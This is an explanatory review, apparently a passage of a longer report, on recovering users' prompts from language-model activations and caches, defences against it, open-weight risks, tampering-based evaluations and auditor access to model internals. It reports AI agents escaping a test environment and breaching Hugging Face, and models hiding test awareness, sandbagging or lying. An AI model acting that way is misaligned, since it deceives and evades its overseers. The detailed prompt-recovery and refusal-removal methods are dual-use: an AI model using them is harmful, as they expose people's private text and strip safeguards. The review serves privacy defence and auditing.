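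If there are 50,000 possible tokens, recovering a 20-token text one token at a time takes at most 20 × 50,000 = 1 million checks. Guessing the whole text at once could take 50,000²⁰ checks, or about 10⁹⁴.

Nikolaou and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that recovery still works if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates' activations. If those activations are 0.2 apart, noise of length 0.09 still leaves the observed activation closer to the correct one.

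In practice the search takes far fewer than a million checks, because the eavesdropper can calculate how the input would have to change to match the activation and try the tokens in that direction first. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly this way, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. The method also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, and it had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

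All of these recoveries used an activation for every position. The proof implies that the last activation alone identifies the prompt, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find that prompt, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work.

### How much text the later studies recovered

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied how recovery fails, using the last layer of GPT-2. They treated each unknown token as a point that could move freely through embedding space, adjusted it until it produced the right activation, and only then looked for the nearest real token. This method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token web texts exactly. With more computation and a wider choice of candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5% of 200 texts, taking 27.5 seconds per token.

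Nikolaou and colleagues' method was much faster on a shared set of 100 prompts, at 0.65 seconds per token, and made no errors. But results from the slower method showed that an eavesdropper can tell when a recovery has gone wrong, even without seeing the original text. After the first wrong token, the recovered text no longer reproduces the observed activations, and by the end the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery.

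GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested split inference on ten newer models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with up to 30 billion parameters. The user's machine ran the first five blocks. The prompts were general questions, averaging 36 tokens, and patients' questions to doctors, averaging 112 tokens. To recover a prompt, they adjusted the embeddings of all its tokens together until the resulting activations matched the original ones, then replaced each embedding with the nearest real token.

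This simple method recovered at least 92% of the original tokens on every model and more than 98% on every Qwen3 model. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. The table compares it with three methods from 2025, using general questions put to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to suggest likely next words. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) trained a small model to predict the token behind each activation. Each score is the average of the share of recovered tokens that were right and the share of original tokens that were recovered.

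| Method | Score, no defence | Score, half of each activation deleted | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Yu and Xiao | 43.1% | 18.6% | 0.2 |
| Dong and colleagues | 88.3% | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.5% | 95.6% | 9.6 |
| Fan and colleagues | 99.5% | 96.6% | 7.2 |

The times are for one consumer graphics card, and the first does not include training. At a few minutes per prompt, reading every customer's messages would take a lot of computing time, but reading one person's would not.

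Fan and colleagues assume that the server knows all the weights, including those on the user's machine. Dong and colleagues also tested an eavesdropper who doesn't know them all. The eavesdropper collects texts paired with their activations, perhaps by sending messages through the system, and trains a translator from activations to text. With about 9,500 general examples and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the translator scored up to 91% on long descriptions of mental health problems, which resembled its training data, but at most 60% on coding questions. Its output was clean but sometimes left out whole sentences.

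### Which words survive

Private details seem to be among the easier parts of a text to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered content words almost perfectly. Most of their errors were on common function words, whose embeddings lie close together and are easy to confuse. Fan and colleagues found patients' questions harder to protect than general ones, probably because the embeddings of medical terms have few close neighbours.

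A sample from Luo, Yu and Xiao shows the same pattern. The recovered text about a music video had "directs" instead of "directed" and misplaced capital letters, but it kept the director's nationality and first name and the city where filming took place.

An eavesdropper can't trust every recovered content word, though. In one message about a family dispute, Dong and colleagues' method replaced "friend" with "boyfriend" because the two words have very similar embeddings.

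### One vector for a whole passage

An embedding database usually exposes much less than a cache, because it stores one vector per passage. Many embedding models produce that vector by pooling, for example by averaging the vectors at all positions. Different sets of vectors can have the same average. For example, (1, 3) and (3, 1) average to (2, 2), and so do two copies of (2, 2). An eavesdropper also can't work through the passage one token at a time, because the database doesn't store a separate activation for the first token.

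Pooled vectors can still reveal text. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess a passage from its embedding, then repeatedly revise the guess to bring its embedding closer to that of the passage. Słowikowski and Majewski cite this work and later studies as evidence that such leakage is widespread. These methods need a trained model and don't guarantee exact recovery, while position-by-position matching can recover text exactly without any training.

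Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is handling the user's exact words and should have the same legal duties as for the text. They contrast this with a 2024 paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data because training turns text into abstract mathematics. That argument doesn't apply to activations, which the model computes from one person's prompt. The experiments support Nikolaou and colleagues well for split inference and caches. If a company deletes a conversation but keeps its cache, the text can probably still be recovered. The case for treating pooled vectors as exact copies is weaker.

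### System prompts and personal attributes

A system prompt is the text that a company places before a user's conversation to tell the model how to behave, and companies often want to keep it private. It passes through the same layers as any other text, so anyone who can recover a user's message from its activations should be able to recover the system prompt too. The system prompt is also a convenient target because it comes first and processing is causal, meaning that later text can't affect the activations of earlier text, so its activations are the same whatever the user types.

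The studies of activations tested users' messages and ordinary documents, so it remains an inference that system prompts can be recovered from activations too. Dong and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions system prompts only as a target for methods that read a model's outputs. An outsider may not need activations. When Cywiński and colleagues tried to expose an encoded instruction in a prompt, prefill worked much better than any readout.

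An outsider might also recover private text through a shared cache. Some services reuse the cache when two prompts start the same way, so a faster reply could show the outsider that a guess was right. Luo, Shao and colleagues consider this impractical where the service stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, because the outsider must guess a whole block at once. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. That figure assumes random guessing, but many system prompts open with predictable phrases. Someone with direct access to the cache can check one token at a time.

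Recovering a personal attribute takes much less information than recovering exact text. Identifying one of four age groups takes two bits, while a 36-token question can take more than 500. Song and Raghunathan showed that embeddings can reveal sensitive attributes of a text. Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that activations from a handful of positions can be enough to infer a writer's age or native language. The text doesn't have to state either trait. A defence that garbles most of the words could therefore still leave such traits readable.

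### Adding noise and deleting values

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the activations. Another, sparsification, sets the smallest values in each activation to zero before it is sent. Fan and colleagues tested both, along with their own defence, PriPert, which also deletes values, but ones chosen to maximise the distortion in what an eavesdropper would infer.

PriPert relies on the fact that changes of the same size to an activation can have very different effects on the recovered input. Suppose the first layers multiply one input number by 10 and another by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in the first output shifts its recovered input number by 0.01, while the same error in the second output shifts the other by 1. Random noise affects both outputs, so a change concentrated on the second can distort the recovered input more than noise of the same size.

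The table shows results for general questions to the smallest Qwen3 model. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria, including accuracy and style.

| Defence | Strength | Original tokens recovered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Weakest | 98% | 3.16 |
| Random noise | Second strongest | 87% | 2.64 |
| Random noise | Strongest | 3% | 0.54 |
| Sparsification | 10% deleted | 98% | 3.13 |
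| Sparsification | 50% deleted | 86% | 2.36 |
| Sparsification | 90% deleted | 23% | 1.62 |
| PriPert | 10% deleted | 80% | 3.22 |
| PriPert | 50% deleted | 31% | 2.92 |
| PriPert | 90% deleted | 2% | 2.34 |

Noise strong enough to protect the text made the answers useless. PriPert offers a much better trade-off, but the average grades overstate the quality of its answers, which can keep their clarity and style while losing substance. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, raising the share of values PriPert deleted from 10% to 50% lowered the average grade for accuracy and completeness from 3.75 to 2.73, and the eavesdropper still recovered 41% of the tokens.

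One example shows both problems. A user asked why some people enjoy being scared by horror films or roller coasters. With half the values deleted, the recovered prompt was mostly gibberish but still contained "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast", which is enough to guess the topic. The model replied that the phrase was a "classic metaphor for societal divides". This doesn't answer the question, though Fan and colleagues call the reply coherent and on topic.

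PriPert takes about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a user's machine with a powerful graphics card, compared with about 1 second for the simpler defences. Protecting only the most important tokens, such as names, could reduce PriPert's time to about 1.2 seconds, but the user's machine would first have to identify those tokens.

Dong and colleagues found a similar conflict at the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. When they randomly deleted at least 70% of the activation values, the model did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, but the recovered text still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the original. In another of their tests, a method that recovered no correct tokens scored 44, so a score above 70 indicates less recovery than it might seem to. Rounding the model's weights to 4 or 8 bits hardly affected recovery.

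They also tried differential privacy, which adds noise to give a formal guarantee that no observed activation is more than e^ε times as likely under one prompt as under another. At one setting that reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, ε was 5,000 and recovery was as good as before. A factor of e⁵⁰⁰⁰ is too large for the guarantee to mean anything in practice.

A defence can also be learned. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained activations to carry as little information about the prompt as possible while remaining useful for the task. They report a better balance of privacy, usefulness and speed than existing defences, with text inversion succeeding up to 35% less.

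### Running more layers at home

If the model is split later, the user's machine runs more layers and an eavesdropper has more computation to reverse. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026), a simple decoder recovered 59% of tokens when the user's machine ran the first two layers of Mistral 7B, and 35% when it ran the first eight. Each extra layer added about 3 milliseconds per token, compared with nearly 80 for the network.

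These figures probably understate the risk, because the decoder had only about 880 training examples and read each token without its neighbours. The test set had just 221 tokens, and results varied by about 10 points between runs. Depth offers less protection when the eavesdropper has the model's weights. Dong and colleagues recovered most of their 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle of a 32-layer model, with a token score of 87%. On short prompts to Llama 2, their score fell from 88% at layer 2 to 56% at the last layer, where they still recovered 4% of prompts exactly.

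Cunningham therefore assumes that the user's layers have private weights, for example because the user has fine-tuned them. Private weights seem to hinder methods that rely on knowing the exact weights. When Dong and colleagues used an imitation of the model to attack a medical fine-tune of Llama 3, their best score was 43%. But their trained translator scored up to 79% when they moved it from one Llama version to another, so small differences in weights may not stop an eavesdropper who has example texts.

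The model's replies need protection too. In Cunningham's system, the server returns activations to the user's machine, which runs the last two layers and chooses the next word. Those activations are as close to the output as the ones the user's machine sends are to the input, so the user has to run more layers locally at both ends of the model.

The system produced 8 to 9 tokens per second over a typical internet connection. The same home graphics card ran the whole 7-billion-parameter model at about 39 tokens per second, with no privacy risk from a server. Split inference therefore makes sense mainly for models too large to run at home.

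### Secure hardware and encryption

Secure hardware keeps the data in part of a processor hidden from the machine's operator. According to Cunningham, this takes two to three times the normal running time. Cryptographic methods let a server compute on data it can't read. They take 8 to 50 times the normal running time when several parties share the computation, and 100 to 1,000 times with homomorphic encryption, which lets one server work on encrypted numbers directly. Cunningham gives these figures for comparison and didn't measure them.

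An earlier paper, *PermLLM* (2024), combined cryptography with random reordering of values to reduce computation and communication. On a 6-billion-parameter model, it reported needing orders of magnitude less of both than existing private methods. The method relied on a third party to prepare some of the random numbers and follow the protocol honestly.

Secure hardware protects only the data that stays inside it, so caches exposed outside it can leak private text. Luo, Shao and colleagues recovered users' inputs from caches in three ways. The first reverses the model's arithmetic, which works on some older models but not on newer ones that compress the cache. The second matches candidate tokens against the cache one at a time and works at any layer. The third has the model restate the cached text.

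The KV-Cloak defence scrambles the KV cache with secret matrices and reorders each block of data differently, so that an eavesdropper can't learn a fixed pattern. The service can reverse the scrambling exactly, so the model loses almost no accuracy. In the paper's tests, recovered text was no better than random noise, and the added delay was mostly under 1%. KV-Cloak offers a far better trade-off than any of the defences for split inference, but it solves an easier problem, because the party that stores a cache doesn't need to understand it, while a server in split inference has to compute with the activations it receives.

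## What do open weights change, and who should see activations?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its activations, but they can also retrain the model, which has usually recovered more information. Reading activations therefore adds little to the misuse risk of an open-weight model. It matters more when someone can see activations without controlling the model, as on a shared server or in an outside audit. Researchers have made a good case for letting evaluators see activations under supervision, but most outside evaluators still rely mainly on the text a model produces.

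### What each level of access reveals

| Access | Refused or hidden information within reach | Private text within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Facts the model gives on some attempts, secrets it hints at | Parts of its prompt that the model repeats |
| Text with token probabilities or prefill | Answers the model rates as true but rarely gives, many planted secrets | Hidden instructions in the prompt |
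| Activations | Refused ratings, unspoken signs that the model has recognised a test, some secrets that prefill misses | Most of the prompt, and often all of it for someone who also has the weights |
| Full weights | Suppressed skills, much of the knowledge that unlearning hid | Text the model memorised in training, but nobody else's prompts |

Text alone can reveal a lot, because a model that usually withholds a fact may give it when asked again. Token probabilities show how likely the model was to give each answer, so anyone who can see them doesn't have to keep asking. Prefill, in which the user writes part of the model's reply, works only if the service allows it.

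Full weights let someone read a model's activations, edit them, and fine-tune the model. But the weights contain nothing about other people's conversations. Someone who downloads the model that a company uses for customer support can't learn what its customers typed without the activations from those customers' messages.

### How much readouts add to misuse

Fine-tuning an open-weight model or removing its refusal direction can make it write a long set of instructions that it would otherwise refuse to write. For knowledge that isn't in the prompt, activation readouts have so far recovered only ratings, single words and short answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, for example, fine-tuning brought out most of the missing facts, while probes could only flag false answers.

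Readouts have an advantage when someone wants the same attribute for a huge number of people or texts. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a linear probe on 4,096 numbers adds only about 8,000. A company that already runs the model on its customers' messages could therefore try to estimate each customer's age group or native language with almost no extra computation. The company could also have a language model classify the messages, so the probe mainly reduces the computation needed for profiling.

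A hosted service that returned activations would create a different risk, because its customers don't have the weights and a probe might give them ratings that the model refuses to give and that they couldn't easily get another way. They would still need labelled examples, and a rating is far less useful than a procedure. The service would also reveal information about its own model. Charnock and colleagues warn that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that activations make reverse engineering easier.

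Private text in shared systems is the most serious case, because an eavesdropper on split inference or a stored cache can use the activations to recover another person's words. Fine-tuning the model can't reveal that text.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

A company that hosts a closed model can run other programs alongside it on its servers. One might screen prompts and replies for dangerous content, while another watches accounts for signs of misuse so that the company can ban the user. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own machine, where they don't have to install any filters and nobody else sees their requests. The developer also can't withdraw the downloaded copies, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out.

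Refusal training remains in a model when its weights are released, because it changes the weights themselves, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. Companies that host open models could still filter and monitor requests, but anyone with enough hardware can run the models themselves.

To keep working after the weights are released, a protection has to be part of the model and survive retraining. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is the most promising option, although Rosati and colleagues dispute how much it slows relearning. Researchers have also tried training models to resist later changes. *TamperBench* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing models against fine-tuning and other changes, mentions dozens of defences from the past several years.

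Removing knowledge in a way that resists retraining can leave a model barely usable as an assistant. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. The method that best resisted retraining left a model that scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original.

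### Capability and use in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, that gap was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap in cybersecurity seems to be slightly larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had earlier tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found gaps of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has grown again.

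AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If a closed model first shows a dangerous skill in January, an open model might have it by summer, without the closed model's filters and account checks. AISI doesn't assume this will always happen, and its results can't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

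Businesses already use these models widely. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found Chinese open-weight models across the American economy, and attributed their spread to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the committees found an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day.

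The committees also concluded that much of this use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. A company can download the weights, so the developer may have no customer records showing who uses its model.

### Tampering as a test of what a model can do

An evaluator who searches for effective prompts finds only a lower limit on a model's capability, because another prompt might work better. Che and colleagues propose also testing models after changing their activations or weights, which they call model tampering. They compare such testing to designing a building for several times its expected load.

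They used the eight unlearning methods, including RMU, ELM and RR, to make 65 versions of Llama 3 8B. They then tried to restore the lost knowledge with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would get 25%.

| Version | No attack | Best prompt method | Best tampering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
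| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |

An evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that RR had removed nearly all the knowledge. Fine-tuning undid most of the effect within 16 training steps and restored more than 30 percentage points for every method that had preserved the model's general abilities. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more retraining.

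The better of two types of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt method on 64 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues then tested a prompt method that AISI had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 versions. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a high enough estimate of how well prompt methods can do, but not a guaranteed upper limit. The evidence is also limited to versions of one small model.

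Editing activations was generally less effective than fine-tuning, but the versions that revealed more knowledge after such edits also tended to reveal more when prompted. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of how a version would perform against the most effective prompts, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

The meaning of a tampering score depends on how the company will release the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can repeat the tampering, so the score measures a real risk. If users will see only text, the score may overstate what they could get out of the model, and the difference is a safety margin. Testing before release is especially important for open weights because the company can't take them back. But Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety tests for Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include tampering.

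### The case for showing evaluators activations

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't test a model thoroughly enough from its outputs alone. No auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts. An auditor who sees only the final reply also can't tell the model's behavior from that of its filters, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying problem. Models' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable evidence, because they often don't match the reasoning that produced the answer.

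Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only text can only collect examples and look for flattery, while one who sees activations can test whether a classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, they consider this stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers. That seems too optimistic, since a probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is absent, as Kaleem's unlearning tests showed.

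The argument for giving evaluators access to activations is stronger when models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which readouts showed unspoken awareness of a test at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the model's text. An evaluator who saw only the text would have missed most of these cases. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or test awareness, and to be able to suppress that awareness by editing activations, as Anthropic has done in its own tests. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator and would benefit from these changes.

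In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much each additional level of access to a model helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to detect lies by four open-weight models that had been told to deceive. Some networks received only the question and reply, others also received token probabilities, and the rest received all of these plus activations from one or more layers.

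Access to activations from a single layer, the one closest to the output, raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 example transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with one layer and 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and all 3,000 transcripts. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral, where detection kept improving with deeper layers, but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

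Most of this success didn't carry over to other kinds of lies. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. When models lied by changing their answer to a question under pressure, detection was close to chance for Llama and Mistral, and token probabilities worked slightly better than activations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the networks had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. Auditors rarely have examples of the kind of lie they are looking for, so they should probably expect an AUC closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

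One layer may also be too little for other audits. In a second experiment, a dishonest developer ran a small classifier on a different input from the one the auditor sent, then returned that response. The auditor couldn't detect this from the final predictions, and the layer closest to the input gave useful evidence that later layers didn't. For measuring unfair treatment of two groups, more queries helped much more than activations did, because the outputs already contain the information needed.

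The best kind of access for evaluators depends on what they want to find out. Being able to fine-tune a model has been more useful for finding hidden skills than being able to read its activations. Activations have a clearer advantage for things the model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, though evaluators still have to confirm those readings by other means.

### Security, privacy and supervised access

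*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at minimum have black-box access, which lets them test a model without seeing its internals, partly because this carries fewer risks than deeper access. Text-based tests also work on any model and show how the system behaves, whereas a readout can identify a property that never affects an answer. The paper leaves open when an audit needs deeper access.

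Developers' main objection is that deeper access could expose trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues give an example of how seemingly harmless data could do this. An auditor who sees both an activation and its product with a weight can calculate the weight. An activation of 2 and a product of 6 give a weight of 3. Withholding the weights therefore doesn't protect them if the auditor can ask for any internal number. Evaluators may also find ways around a model's safeguards, and their notes could help others misuse the model if they leaked.

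Privacy is a separate problem, since activations from real conversations can reveal what users wrote. An evaluator can avoid most of this risk by reading activations only from their own test prompts. If the evaluator needs a comparison with real use, the developer could run the readout and share only the totals, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer's work.

Several arrangements allow an evaluator to use activations without taking a copy of the model:

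| Arrangement | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The evaluator sends a test to the developer's server, which runs it on the model and returns the results | Results may still help someone reconstruct the model |
| Substitute model | The evaluator writes tests on a mock model, and the developer runs them on the real one | The evaluator can't freely explore the real model |
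| Work on site | The evaluator uses the model in a secure room at the developer's offices | The developer controls the building, and travel costs time |
| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs the test without exposing the model | Everyone involved has to be online at the same time |

Other industries already manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, since AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers. Charnock and colleagues also suggest measures such as temporary accounts and records of everything an evaluator opens.

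*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI (2026), recommends that security concerns shouldn't stop evaluations that are critical for safety. The report drew on discussions with 39 experts, including staff of leading AI companies. Given how much one layer helped in the lie-detection tests, a developer could start by sharing activations from a few layers, on the evaluator's own prompts, and share more when an audit needs it.

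Being on site doesn't guarantee useful access, though. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices carrying out the only outside investigation. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

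### What companies and laws provide

Developers mostly decide how much to show. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing their work after reviewing the text for confidentiality and accuracy. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (May 2026) reported another voluntary arrangement, but early access doesn't necessarily include activations.

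The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and calls for companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without saying exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues think the Code's state-of-the-art standard corresponds to a limited view of a model's internals, and that full white-box access would count as a more innovative practice. Apollo notes that the Code specifically mentions access to activations, where appropriate, for a company's own evaluators. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it.

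Evaluators also have little time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is hardly enough time to design a new readout and test it on models with known secrets.

American rules include less about access. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues say the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law's narrow definition of these incidents. Apollo suggests that the US government could set standards by requiring rigorous evaluations of the models it buys for high-stakes work.

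American policy on open weights has focused largely on competition with China. The House committees recommend building an American alternative and finding out which Chinese models organisations are running. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Both proposals encourage open release by American developers, although an American model's weights would also come without its filters.

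Despite its warnings, AISI also sees benefits in open release. An organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending text or activations to a provider, and the developer can't later change or withdraw that copy. Researchers can study the internals without asking permission, as some AISI staff do. The House committees worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. With open weights, outsiders can look for such behaviour using readouts and fine-tuning, which they generally can't do with the leading closed American models.
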